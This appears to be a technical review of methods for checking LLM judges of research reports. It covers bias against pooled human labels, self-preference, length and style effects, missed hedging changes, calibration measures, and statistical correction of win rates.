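*DRBench Pro* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) used narrower questions and a judge from Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro. It divided the grading of research reports into 44,102 criteria, each used to check whether a report covers one particular relationship between two topics. Gemini's verdicts matched human labels with a macro-F1 of 0.893, where 1 is a perfect match. Macro-F1 counts both missed cases and false alarms and averages over the possible verdicts.

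The UN checklist also consisted of short, factual-looking questions, but GPT-4o gave far more points than the experts did. Both the models and the questions differ. Asking whether a report covers a named relationship leaves much less room for opinion than asking whether it "seems complete." An evaluator who can break a rubric into such specific questions may get closer agreement, but risks leaving out qualities that are hard to break down, such as insight.

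### Pooled labels

A comparison with a human baseline is fair only if the judge and the human raters are measured against the same target. Many studies measure how well the judge agrees with the average of several raters' scores, then compare that with how well individual raters agree with one another. This favours the judge, because an average is less noisy than a single rater's score and therefore easier to match.

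The size of the advantage follows from a formula. If the raters' scores all correlate with one another at r, then one more rater's scores correlate with the average of m raters at

r√m / √(1 + (m − 1)r).

With r = 0.57 and three raters, this gives 0.67. A fourth expert who is no better than the other three would seem to beat the human baseline by 0.10.

Liu and colleagues describe the 0.59 as the correlation between GPT-6 Astra's scores and the human scores. If it is the average of Astra's correlations with each expert, the right baseline is 0.57, and Astra does as well as an expert. If they averaged the experts' scores before calculating the correlation, the right baseline is about 0.67, and Astra falls somewhat short.

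The same caution applies to GPT-4o-mini's 74.7% on the first set of research reports in LongJudgeBench. GPT-4o-mini was compared with the average score of the three experts who graded those reports. The experts' own reported agreement was lower, at 68.4%, but because of that averaging, the difference doesn't show that GPT-4o-mini is the better grader.

*When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, November 2026) measured this effect on short texts from software engineering. One of its datasets has 400 commit messages, the notes in which programmers explain a change to their code. Six people had rated how well each message gives the reason for the change. The paper measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does but also works for ordered scores.

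On the 200 messages that people disputed most, GPT-4's agreement with the median human score was 0.63, while the six raters' agreement with one another was 0.40, an apparent lead for GPT-4 of 0.24 (calculated before rounding). The researchers then compared each rater's scores with the median of the other five. This raised the human figure to 0.57 and cut GPT-4's lead to 0.06, too little to distinguish from chance. Over all 400 messages, the same change turned GPT-4's lead of 0.05 into a deficit of 0.03.

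Looking only at disputed texts creates a second distortion. If an evaluator selects texts because certain raters disagreed about them, those raters' agreement on them is bound to be low. The selection does not lower the agreement of a judge that played no part in it in this way. He et al. demonstrated the effect with human raters alone. On disputed summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo led the human baseline by 0.43. When one of the human raters took the model's place and the other two determined which summaries counted as disputed, that rater led by 0.48 on Java and 0.39 on Python. Under the same conditions, GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 on Java and 0.30 on Python.

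Newer models did not close the gap in this study. GPT-5.5 fell below the held-out human baseline on all nine combinations of dataset and quality. When it rated the reasons given in commit messages, its agreement was 0.60, compared with 0.78 for people. It did well on research reports, though the texts, questions and measures all differed. A favourable check against human raters on one kind of text does not show that a judge is reliable on another.

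An evaluator can avoid pooled labels by holding out each rater in turn, as He and colleagues did, or by comparing the judge with each rater separately and averaging the results. The second method also works with two raters because it doesn't require averaging their scores. Both methods require individual ratings, so anyone who collects human ratings should keep and publish each rater's scores, not just the averages.

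He and colleagues also propose a single score for a judge, based on individual ratings. It rescales the average distance between the judge's score and each person's, so that 0 means the judge is no closer to people than random scores are, and 1 means it is as close as people are to one another. Texts that people agree on count for more. As a judge of commit messages, GPT-5.5 scored 0.75 when rating the reasons they gave and 0.70 when rating how well they described the change itself.

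### Scores that people have already seen

A quicker check is to show people the judge's score and ask whether it is reasonable, instead of having them work out their own. In the image study that tested GPT-4V in all three modes, reviewers checked the model's separate scores this way and accepted 69.9% of them. Such approval rates are easy to misread.

Judge 1 in the invented example at the start scored every report one point higher than the human raters did. If raters accept any score within one point of their own, they will accept all three of Judge 1's scores, and the judge will appear 100% accurate. Having raters score the reports without seeing the judge's scores, then comparing the two sets, would reveal the inflation.

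Seeing the judge's score may also influence the rater. Someone who would have given a report a 6 may look for strengths after seeing an 8 and decide that 8 is fair. A written explanation from the judge could strengthen this effect, because it points to the report's merits and may not mention what is missing. For example, after reading praise for the coverage of the chemistry answer that scored 9.26, a rater could easily overlook how little of it dealt with the user's question.

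An acceptance rate is also hard to interpret without a human baseline. If reviewers accept 70% of a judge's scores, that could be poor or excellent, depending on how many of another person's scores they would accept. The evaluator can find out by mixing the judge's scores with scores from human raters and hiding the source of each. If reviewers accept 70% of the judge's scores and 72% of the human ones, the judge's scores are about as acceptable as a person's. They could still be too high, so the evaluator should also have people score at least some of the reports without seeing the judge's scores.

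## Finding out why the judge favours one system

Comparing a judge with human raters can show that it favours one system too strongly, but not why. The right fix depends on the cause. Switching to a judge from another model family may help if the cause is self-preference, but it won't if judges from every family reward the same style.

### Stories by reasoning models

*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (November 2026) reports a very clear case of exaggerated preference. It covers stories of about 500 words, not research reports, and its judges were Llama and Qwen models, not GPT. It is still useful here because people and the model judges assessed the same pairs, and the researchers also measured the style of every story.

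They gave 20 story ideas to reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, and to models from the same company without that training. This produced 60 pairs of stories. Seven students of English and psychology read each pair without knowing which model wrote which story, and had to pick a winner. The judges scored each story separately from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as empathy and engagement, and the story with the higher average won.

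| Reasoning model and its rival | Human votes for the reasoning model | Pairs it won with the judges | Its average lead in the judges' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (automatic reasoning) and GPT-4o | 60.0% | 100% | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 (long reasoning) and GPT-4o | 62.9% | 100% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 42.9% | 95% | 0.21 |
| All 60 pairs | 55.2% | 98.3% | 0.41 |

The judges chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs. Even the student who liked the reasoning models most chose them in only 80% of pairs, so the difference between counting people's votes and counting the judges' pairs doesn't explain the gap. An earlier check hadn't revealed this disagreement. It used a set of older stories, which differed much more in quality, and the judges' scores correlated with people's at 0.64.

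Sentence length partly explains the judges' preference. GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's, and stories with shorter sentences tended to score higher (the correlation between sentence length and engagement score was −0.70). But the students also tended to prefer the story with shorter sentences, so this is not purely a fault of the judges. Sentence length also can't explain the DeepSeek result, because R1 and V3 write sentences of almost the same length and R1 still won 19 of 20 pairs. Total length doesn't explain the results either. R1's stories were 95 words longer than V3's and GPT-5's were 41 words shorter than GPT-4o's, yet R1 and GPT-5 both won almost every time.

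A preference for familiar text does not seem to explain the judges' choices. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a given model, so familiar text has low perplexity. The researchers calculated it with Llama 3.1 70B, one of the judges, and the reasoning model's story had the higher perplexity in all 60 pairs. A judge drawn to familiar text would have picked the other story every time. The main cause remains unknown. It could be something the researchers had no reliable way to measure, such as polish or how openly a story states its emotions.

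### How a small lean becomes a large margin

DeepSeek-R1 led by only 0.21 points on a five-point scale but won 95% of its pairs. This is possible because a win by 0.01 points counts as much as a win by two. If two systems' reports are about equally good, the judge's slight preference for one system decides most of the pairs.

Suppose the systems are equal on average, the judge leans towards system A by b points, and the difference between their scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of s. If the differences follow a normal distribution,

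A's share of wins = Φ(b / s),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The table shows the result of a lean of 0.2 points.

| Standard deviation of the score differences | A's share of wins |
|---|---|
| 1.0 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 66% |
| 0.2 | 84% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

The DeepSeek figures fit this formula well. For a single quality, the score differences had a standard deviation of about 0.31, so a lead of 0.21 should win about 75% of comparisons. Averaging the five qualities reduces this variation. If the qualities' score differences vary independently, the standard deviation falls to 0.14 and the expected share of wins rises to 94%.

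Averaging repeated scores reduces their variation but not the judge's preference for one system, so the win rate can become more lopsided as an evaluator averages more scores.

Human votes stay closer to 50% partly because tastes differ. Two students agreed on the better story only 52% of the time. Even if the students had preferred the reasoning models as strongly as the judges did on average, their votes would have been less one-sided. The gap between 98.3% and 55.2% may therefore overstate how differently the judges and the students valued the stories. Reporting the average score difference next to the win rate lets readers see whether a preference is strong or merely consistent.

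### Narrowing down the causes

An easy way to start is to read the judge's written explanations. In *DeepResearch RewardBench*, Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) analysed 52 cases in which at least two of three judges (Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) misjudged the same set of research reports. A choice was wrong if it contradicted a ranking that other models had produced using detailed rubrics and PhD-level annotators had checked.

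In 33 of the 52 cases, the judge used criteria that were not in the rubric. On a question about improving small language models, for example, all three judges preferred a report with recent sources and concrete test results, while the rubric gave more weight to explaining why small models learn better from a larger model's output than from trial and error. But the judges apparently compared the reports without seeing the rubric, so these cases mostly show that judges choosing their own criteria will often choose ones that differ from the rubric's. Four other cases involved length or structure, four involved missing or invented citations, and four involved gaps in the judge's knowledge. In the remaining seven, Gemini gave no explanation.

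This error analysis included no GPT models. GPT-4.1 picked the right report in 91.9% of pairs, the best result of the 19 models tested, though it had helped score some of the reports at an early stage.

A model's explanation may also leave out what actually influenced its choice. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JudgeProfile*, worked from the choices themselves. They asked 21 judges which of two answers was better overall and, in separate prompts, which had more of each of 87 qualities, such as clarity, detail and correctness. They then fitted the equation

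probability of choosing A = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁d₁ + … + w₈₇d₈₇)),

where each d records which answer has more of one quality and each w is the weight of that quality in the judge's choices.

When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of comparisons of single qualities, though on only 64.2% for factual accuracy. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to come from how they weighted the qualities. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

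Someone with 40 questions can't estimate 87 weights but could try estimating weights for five or six qualities. Those weights would still be correlations. If system A's reports are longer and also have more headings, the equation can't reliably separate the effect of length on the judge's verdict from the effect of headings, so separating them requires a test that changes one feature at a time.

### Self-preference

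A GPT judge that gives top marks to a GPT-based system may be biased, or the system may be the best. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) shows how to tell these apart. Its judges came from four families of open-weight models. Each judge compared answers from every pair of families on 194 chat prompts, in both orders, making 9,312 judgments in all. No judge assessed its own answers, so the experiment measures preference for a family.

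The better test gives the same answers to different judges. The more obvious test compares a judge's support for its own model family with its support for the others. The table shows both, where support is the percentage of comparisons won, counting a tie as half a win.

| Family | Support from its own judge | Own judge's support for other families | Difference | Other judges' support for this family | Difference |
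|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0 | 46.0 | +16.0 | 54.4 | +7.6 |
| Gemma | 54.3 | 48.6 | +5.7 | 45.9 | +8.4 |
| Llama | 54.2 | 48.6 | +5.6 | 50.9 | +3.4 |
| Yi | 49.7 | 50.1 | −0.4 | 42.1 | +7.6 |

When judges are compared on the same answers, every judge favoured its own model family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points and by 6.7 on average. Comparing how often a judge picks its own family with how often it picks others mixes this bias with answer quality. That comparison makes the Qwen judge look very biased and the Yi judge look fair, but Qwen's answers were the strongest and Yi's the weakest. The other judges also gave Qwen's answers 54.4% of the wins, so most of Qwen's 16-point lead over other families is not favouritism. Yi's judge gave its family's answers slightly less than half of the wins, but that was 7.6 points more than the other judges gave them.

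Some of that lift arises because the other judges also favour their own families. When Qwen's answers face Yi's, for example, the Yi judge favours Yi, which lowers Qwen's support from other judges. If every judge favours its own family by the same amount, an average lift of 6.7 points corresponds to about 5 points relative to a neutral judge. An evaluator comparing a GPT-based system with a Gemini-based one should therefore use comparison judges from neither family.

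Accounting for human verdicts barely changed the own-family effect. Awuni and colleagues had two researchers label answer pairs without knowing the source, and used the 248 pairs that had complete data and on which both researchers agreed. The effect was 0.38 on a log-odds scale with those labels taken into account, compared with 0.37 without them.

Familiarity may be part of the cause. On average, each word or piece of a word in a same-family answer was about twice as probable to the judge as in an answer from another family. When the researchers added this likelihood to their statistical model, the own-family effect shrank by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. That doesn't prove familiarity causes the preference, because something else could make an answer both more predictable and more appealing to the judge. The likelihoods also cover only the first 400 characters of each answer. The preference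 for stories by reasoning models doesn't contradict this result, because none of those models belonged to a judge's family, and familiarity could help explain one preference without explaining the other.

There is less evidence on GPT judges. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.4 graded how well models called software tools, a task for which a program can calculate the correct score. It overrated its own work by 0.012 on average, within the range of −0.024 to +0.034 for the four other models, but by 0.172 on one of four measures. Research reports have no such program, which leaves more room for bias. The UN peacebuilding study allows a rough test on reports. GPT-4o scored its own reports seven points above LLaMA's, while Claude 2 scored GPT-4o's reports three points below LLaMA's.

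Judges may also favour model-written text in general. *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had nine judges, including GPT-4o mini, choose between human and model-written summaries of about 100 words. The judges rarely chose the human summary in both orders. For most judges, the preference for the model's summary grew as its wording moved further from the human one, and it held even for summaries by a tiny model, Gemma 3 1B. People did not rate the summaries, so some of this preference may be deserved. If it is a bias, switching to another judge family won't remove it, which matters when comparing a research system with a human analyst.

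### Length, headings and breadth

In one of the 52 cases, DeepSeek-V3 preferred a report four times as long as the other. It based its choice on the longer report's diagrams, code, section headings and performance figures, which came from a single blog. The shorter report cited the official specification and had the higher rubric score. Length probably matters more often than four cases in 52 suggest, because Liu and colleagues tried to include only reports of similar length. This pair seems to have been included by mistake.

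Breadth can mislead a judge in the same way, as with the overrated chemistry answer in LongJudgeBench that Chen and colleagues describe. But a long report usually also has more headings and covers more topics, so an evaluator can't tell from such cases which quality impressed the judge. To find out, the evaluator can edit reports so that only one quality changes.

| Quality | Edited version | Version to compare it with |
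|---|---|---|
| Headings | The report without its headings, every sentence unchanged | The original |
| Length | The report plus 500 words restating its own points | The original |
| Breadth | The report plus 500 words on a related topic nobody asked about | The report plus 500 words restating its own points |

Testing whether the judge favours breadth requires a different comparison, because adding a topic also makes the report longer. If both versions have 500 extra words, they differ only in the content of those words.

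The evaluator then has the judge score both versions in separate prompts, for perhaps 30 reports from each system, and averages the differences. Suppose system A leads system B by 0.3 points. Removing the headings lowers A's scores by 0.2 and leaves B's unchanged, because B uses few. Headings then account for about two thirds of A's lead. Part of this effect is justified, because headings help readers. If human raters take off 0.05 points for the missing headings, the judge overvalues headings by 0.15 points relative to them.

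Padding text without changing its meaning is harder than it looks. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a language model lengthened sentences with phrases such as "as is well known", which were meant to be filler but add a claim of their own. For 67% of the first batch of 46 lengthened sentences, most of the human annotators thought the meaning had changed. After the researchers blocked such phrases automatically, the figure fell to 11%. Someone should therefore read the edited passages before they go to the judge.

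### Missed changes of meaning

The main experiment in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, from August 2026, tested whether judges detect when a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. The researchers made small edits to single sentences. Some edits changed only the style, such as formatting or word order. Others changed the meaning, for example by saying that a result holds when the original said it "may" hold. Three people decided which edits made a sentence claim more, so the test did not depend on a model's assessment of what had changed.

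Seven judges, none of them GPT models, kept their verdict after 94.5% of the style edits but changed it after only 31.9% of the meaning edits. The stability under style edits is partly due to the researchers setting each judge's threshold so that at least 90% of those edits left the verdict unchanged. The main finding is the low response to meaning edits, which changed the verdict of even the most sensitive judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, only 56.1% of the time.

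| Change of meaning | Share that changed the verdict |
|---|---|
| A stronger quantifier, such as "all" for "some" | 44.5% |
| Extending the claim to another field | 44.5% |
| Removing the conditions under which a result holds | 37.9% |
| Adding an intensifier, such as "substantially" | 23.5% |
| Removing a hedge, such as "may" | 21.0% |

Judges were better at noticing when a claim was too broad for its evidence than when it was too certain. Missing excess certainty can favour one system even if the judge doesn't prefer confident prose. Suppose the evidence shows that demand may rise by 20%. System A writes that it will rise, and system B writes that it may. Careful readers mark A down, but a judge that misses the difference does not, so it rates A more favourably than they do.

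To test this on reports, an evaluator can remove the hedges from three or four claims that the conclusion depends on and see whether the score falls. The edits should affect the conclusion because one changed word in a 9,000-token report may deserve no penalty. If the score stays the same, the evaluator can show the judge each edited claim with its evidence and ask whether the claim overstates the evidence. A correct answer suggests the judge can recognise the fault but overlooks it in a long report or gives it little weight, while a wrong answer suggests it can't recognise the fault.

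### Claims the judge cannot check

A judge that can't access the sources has to assess a figure by how plausible it looks, and precise figures can look well researched. In another case from Liu and colleagues, one report on machine learning had 40 real references. The rival report had no real references but gave details such as a "60.82% power reduction". Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote that the rival's citations might not be real, but still chose it for being specific.

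A judge that lacks relevant knowledge can also mistake a true claim for a false one. Two reports on Chinese cinema gave a film's takings as 154.46 yi yuan. A yi is 100 million, so this is about $2.1 billion, the actual record set by *Nezha 2* in 2025. Qwen3-235B read yi as billion, arrived at $21.5 billion, and called the figure fabricated. It did not object to the same figure in the other report. A judge that lacks recent information could therefore penalise the system that is better at finding it.

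*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) uses claims about invented people, so judges have no prior knowledge to rely on. Judges accepted lies and truths at nearly the same rates. Two smaller judges also accepted many more lies when three news outlets carried them instead of one, even with a note stating that every article was a reprint of the same story. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the note into account. A weaker judge could similarly find a research report more credible because it cites three copies of one press release.

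A judge that sees only the reports may miss many unsupported claims. *DeepFact* (2026) planted false sentences in research reports to test fact-checking systems. Excluding those sentences, 27.0% of the claims in its test set were unsupported. If one system makes more unsupported claims than another, the judge may not detect the difference.

Giving the judge the correct information helps, but it may not be enough. In *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026), models acted as judges in court cases where a lawyer's argument contained a planted error and the correct record was available. The error reached only 2.9% of 3,832 rulings, though the models may have remembered some of the cases instead of checking the record. They named and rejected the error in just 9% of rulings, or 25% when the prompt stated that this was their duty. A report judge that doesn't mention errors may not lower the score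 for them, so its prompt should ask it to list errors before scoring.

Planted errors can also show whether a judge lacks the knowledge to spot mistakes or is insensitive to them. The evaluator changes a few important figures in a report, then has the judge score the original and the altered version, both with and without the source passages. If the altered version scores lower only when the sources are present, the judge lacked the knowledge to spot the errors. If it scores no lower even with the sources, the judge either didn't use them or gives accuracy too little weight. The evaluator scores the original both ways because adding the sources to the prompt could change the score by itself.

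## Measuring the judge's confidence and correcting its results

An evaluator who can't remove a judge's errors can still find out how common they are and which verdicts are most doubtful. People can then review those verdicts, and the evaluator can adjust the overall result for the remaining errors. Both steps need human verdicts on some of the reports.

### Four sources of confidence

The simplest way to estimate a judge's confidence in a verdict is to prompt the judge to state it. For example, the judge might pick report A and add "85%". This works with any model and takes almost no extra computation, but the model generates the number like any other text, and it is usually too high.

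An evaluator can also use the probabilities that the model assigns to "A" and "B", as with weighted scores. These are of little use if the judge gives its reasons first, because the reasons have already determined the answer. In their study of judgment distributions, Wang and colleagues measured the spread of GPT-4o's probabilities when it named the better of two answers. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average standard deviation was 0.065 without written reasons and 0.002 with them. Writing reasons made GPT-4o more confident but did not improve its accuracy, which was 90.5% without reasons and 88.6% with them.

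Repeating the call gives a third measure of confidence. If the judge picks A in eight of ten runs, its confidence is 80%. Ten runs cost ten times as much as one, and a judge that makes the same error every time looks certain. In Yagubyan's experiment, different judges agreed with each other only 76% of the time, less often than one judge agreed with itself. Adding a second judge can therefore reveal uncertainty that repeating the first would miss.

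If the judge scores reports separately, the gap between two scores can serve as a measure of its confidence without further judging. But a judge that overrates one system's style by two points will produce wide gaps in that system's favour, and tied scores can hide real differences. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score chat answers from 0 to 100, and it used only about 20 different scores. On 3,662 pairs where its scores tied but the reference scores did not, GPT-5 picked a winner 97.9% of the time when it compared the answers directly, and was right on 78.5% of those pairs.

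*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a model's token probabilities can be accurate when its stated confidence is not, or the reverse, so an evaluator should say which one a result is based on.

### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, measures how far confidence is from accuracy. The evaluator groups verdicts by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

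ECE = sum over groups of (verdicts in group / all verdicts) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Here is an invented example with 100 verdicts.

| Confidence | Verdicts | Accuracy | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60 | 75% | 0.20 | 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.12 |
| 75% | 40 | 60% | 0.15 | 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06 |

The ECE is 0.12 + 0.06, or 0.18. The formula ignores the sign of each gap, so an underconfident judge can have the same ECE. The evaluator should therefore also compare average confidence with accuracy. Here they are 87% and 69%, so the judge is overconfident.

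A low ECE does not make confidence useful. If this judge reported 69% on every verdict, its ECE would be zero, but nobody could tell from its confidence which verdicts to check. Small samples also inflate ECE. With 100 verdicts split as in the table, even a perfectly calibrated judge would have an ECE of about 0.04 on average, by chance.

No source of confidence is best for every judge. For GPT-5, Landesberg found an average calibration error of 0.12 when the judge estimated the probability that A was better, and 0.27 for token probabilities. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, compared stated confidence with ten repeated runs on pairs of chat answers that people had rated. Repeated runs had a lower calibration error than stated confidence for a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters (an ECE of 0.07 against 0.19), but a higher one for a Llama model with 70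 billion (0.22 against 0.12). *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that, for the same answers, either stated confidence or token probabilities can look better, depending on how the researchers measure them.

Radharapu and colleagues also trained probes on the judges' internal activations, which brought the ECE down to 0.08 for the Qwen model and 0.05 for the Llama model. On RewardBench, where the judges made fewer errors, the probes were underconfident and usually did worse than the judges' stated confidence.

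### Fourteen judges on JudgeBench

Tian and colleagues compared three of these sources in their 2025 study of overconfident judges. They gave 14 models the 350 pairs in JudgeBench, which cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Each judge stated its confidence in one condition and judged every pair ten times in another. For eight models, the researchers also read the token probabilities. The table shows nine of the judges, with their accuracy when they stated their confidence.

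| Judge | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, ten runs | ECE, token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 77.4% | 0.12 | 0.13 | – |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9% | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| o3-mini | 74.3% | 0.16 | 0.18 | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.3% | 0.18 | 0.35 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.1% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.7% | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4o | 49.7% | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
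| GPT-4.1-nano | 26.9% | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 20.3% | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

The weaker judges were not much more confident than the stronger ones. If a judge is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. For stated confidence, that sum is between 82% and 95% for all nine judges, although their accuracy ranges from 20% to 77%. The judges' ECEs therefore differ mostly because their accuracy does.

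Every GPT judge looked more overconfident when the researchers measured its confidence by how often repeated calls agreed than when they asked it to state its confidence. GPT-4o's figures imply that about 97% of its runs agreed with the majority verdict, which was right only half the time.

Tian and colleagues argue that ECE pays too little attention to the verdicts an evaluator would accept without review. They propose the TH-Score, which uses only verdicts with confidence above 90% or below 10%:

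TH-Score = (e^(accuracy − 0.5) − 1) × percentage of verdicts in those ranges.

GPT-4.1 had 38% of its verdicts in those ranges and got 83.5% of them right, so the formula gives a TH-Score of 15.1. The paper reports 7.55. Its other TH-Scores are also about half of what the formula gives, so the ranking of judges is unchanged.

The TH-Score is a poor test of overconfidence because it rewards any accuracy above 50%. A judge that is 95% sure of every verdict but right on only 60% of them gets a positive score of 10.5. The numbers behind the score are more informative. GPT-4.1 was right on 63.1% of all pairs, so outside those ranges it must have been right only about half the time. Its stated confidence was too high, but it still separated fairly good verdicts from ones no better than guesses.

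To reduce overconfidence, the researchers propose an ensemble called LLM-as-a-Fuser. Several judges each give a verdict, a confidence and an explanation, and another model uses these to give the final verdict. With Qwen3-235B as the fuser, accuracy rose to 86.3% and ECE fell to 0.06. A simple majority vote reached 80.0% accuracy and an ECE of 0.11, better than any single judge that stated its confidence. Qwen3-235B overruled the majority correctly on 34 pairs and wrongly on 12, a net gain of 22.

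Only four of the 12 fusers were more accurate than majority voting. GPT-4o, as a fuser, overruled the majority correctly on 6 pairs and wrongly on 112, which brought accuracy back down to 49.7%. An evaluator should therefore try a vote among several different judges first, and add a fuser only if it does better than the vote on human-labelled reports.

These results show that a judge can be very sure and wrong, but they don't measure how overconfident it will be when it scores research reports, which have no answer key.

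### Wide and narrow score gaps

In *Beyond Memory Leaderboards*, Sheverev, Finkelstein and Nikolenko (2026) tested whether the score gap measures confidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored answers to questions about scientific papers from 0 to 10. People then compared pairs of answers without knowing the scores or which system had written each answer. They cast 112 votes and picked a winner in 61 of them.

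| Gap between Gemini's scores | Agreement with the human winner | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 points | 11 of 22 (50%) | 31–69% |
| 2 to 4 points | 9 of 10 (90%) | 60–98% |
| 4 points or more | 29 of 29 (100%) | 88–100% |

Agreement clearly rose with the gap, though the middle row is based on only ten votes. Some of the widest gaps may come from comparisons with a baseline that had no access to the papers and scored about 2 points, which made the better answer obvious.

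Treating gaps of up to one point as ties raised agreement from 63% to 77%, with human ties now included in the count. Sheverev and colleagues advise against claiming that one system is better when the scores differ by less than one or two points. Strong research systems often score that close together, so most comparisons between them would fall in the range where Gemini did no better than guessing. The one-point threshold comes from one judge and one kind of answer, and another judge needs its own threshold.

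### Pairs on which people split

A well-calibrated judge should be less sure when people disagree about which text is better. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025, first released in 2024) found that the judge was no less sure in such cases on one of two sets of chat answers, and only slightly less sure on the other. The table shows how often the judge named a winner.

| Human annotators | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
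|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Disagreed, with strong preferences both ways | 76.0% | 65.0% |
| Mostly called a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |

The judge named fewer winners when people saw a tie. It apparently detected when two answers were similar, but not when they differed in a way that divides readers. Length was a factor in about 40% of the disagreements that the researchers examined, and format in 20% to 32%. Research reports also differ in length and format. If half of readers want a short report and half want a long one, a judge that always picks the long one gives a clear win to the system that writes longer reports, even though half of the readers prefer the other system's.

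Newer tests are more encouraging. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (October 2026), models and three human annotators answered questions about a court's opinion and the dissent in the same case. The models chose "hard to say" more often when the annotators agreed less.

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) tested 13 models on sorting texts into categories. In the studies with more reliable human labels, the models' agreement with one person was about 0.89 when two other people agreed with each other and 0.66 when they didn't. Some of that drop is unavoidable, since another person would also agree with the first less often on the disputed texts. On the disputed texts, the models also disagreed more with one another, and for most models, small changes to the prompt altered more of the answers.

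Both newer tests concern labels, not preferences between long texts, so they don't overturn the earlier result. They do suggest an inexpensive check, which is to run two or three different judges with slightly different prompts and send the pairs they disagree on to human raters.

### Correcting a win rate

An evaluator can use the judge's confidence to choose which verdicts to check, but needs the judge's error rates to correct the overall result. Suppose a judge picks system A's report in 70% of pairs. On a sample that people have also compared, it picks A in 90% of the pairs where people prefer A and in 40% of the pairs where people prefer B.

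Let π be the share of all pairs in which people would prefer A. The judge picks A in 90% of those pairs and in 40% of the rest, so

0.70 = 0.90π + 0.40(1 − π).

This gives 0.30 = 0.50π, so π is 0.60. In 100 pairs, people would prefer A in 60, and the judge picks A in 54 of them. It also picks A in 16 of the other 40, for a total of 70. In general, if the judge's observed share is p, and its rates of picking A are s when people prefer A and f when people prefer B, then

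π = (p − f) / (s − f).

The formula works only if s is larger than f, meaning the judge does better than guessing. The correction can also increase the winner's lead. If people preferred A in more than 80% of pairs, this judge would understate A's share, because it would miss more wins for A than it wrongly added.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For such a test, s is the sensitivity and 1 − f is the specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, applied the formula to six chat models' win rates in Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The correction reduced the average error for all six. Its 95% intervals contained the human win rate 95% to 99% of the time, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

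*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied the same correction to 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers. GPT-5.4 decided whether the two comments in each pair were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones.

### How many human labels it takes

The correction's uncertainty depends on the number of pairs the judge compared (n), and on the numbers of labelled pairs in which people preferred A (m₁) and B (m₀):

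variance of π = [p(1 − p)/n + π²s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − π)²f(1 − f)/m₀] / (s − f)².

The weaker the judge, the more dividing by (s − f)² increases the variance. In the example, s − f is 0.5, so the variance is four times the sum in the brackets. The table shows the margin of error when the judge compares 1,000 pairs and people also label some pairs, preferring A in 60% of those they label.

| Human-labelled pairs | Margin after correction | Margin from human labels alone |
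|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±16 points | ±10 points |
| 200 | ±12 points | ±7 points |
| 400 | ±9 points | ±5 points |

With 100 labels, the corrected result is 60%, give or take 16 points, which doesn't establish that people prefer A. The uncorrected result, 70% give or take 3 points, has a much narrower range, but that range excludes the true value of 60%.

For this judge, it would be better to ignore its verdicts and report only the human labels. Lee and colleagues calculated how accurate a judge must be for the correction to give better results than human labels alone. A judge that is equally accurate in both directions has to match people on more than about 85% of pairs, even with unlimited judge verdicts and two evenly matched systems. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena met the requirement, although GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier set of chat questions. In LongJudgeBench,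 judges' agreement with people on research reports was mostly far below 85%.

Other methods start from the human result and use the judge only to adjust it. One of them, PPI++, calculates

human share for A on labelled pairs + λ × (judge's share on all pairs − judge's share on labelled pairs),

where λ is smaller for a weaker judge. Suppose people prefer A in 57% of 100 labelled pairs, while the judge picks A in 66% of those pairs and 70% of all pairs. The labelled sample seems slightly unfavourable to A, so with λ at 0.57, the estimate rises to 59.3%. With very many judge verdicts, the margin would be about 8 points, a little better than the 10 points from human labels alone. For a typical report judge, this is a safer choice than the Rogan–Gladen formula.

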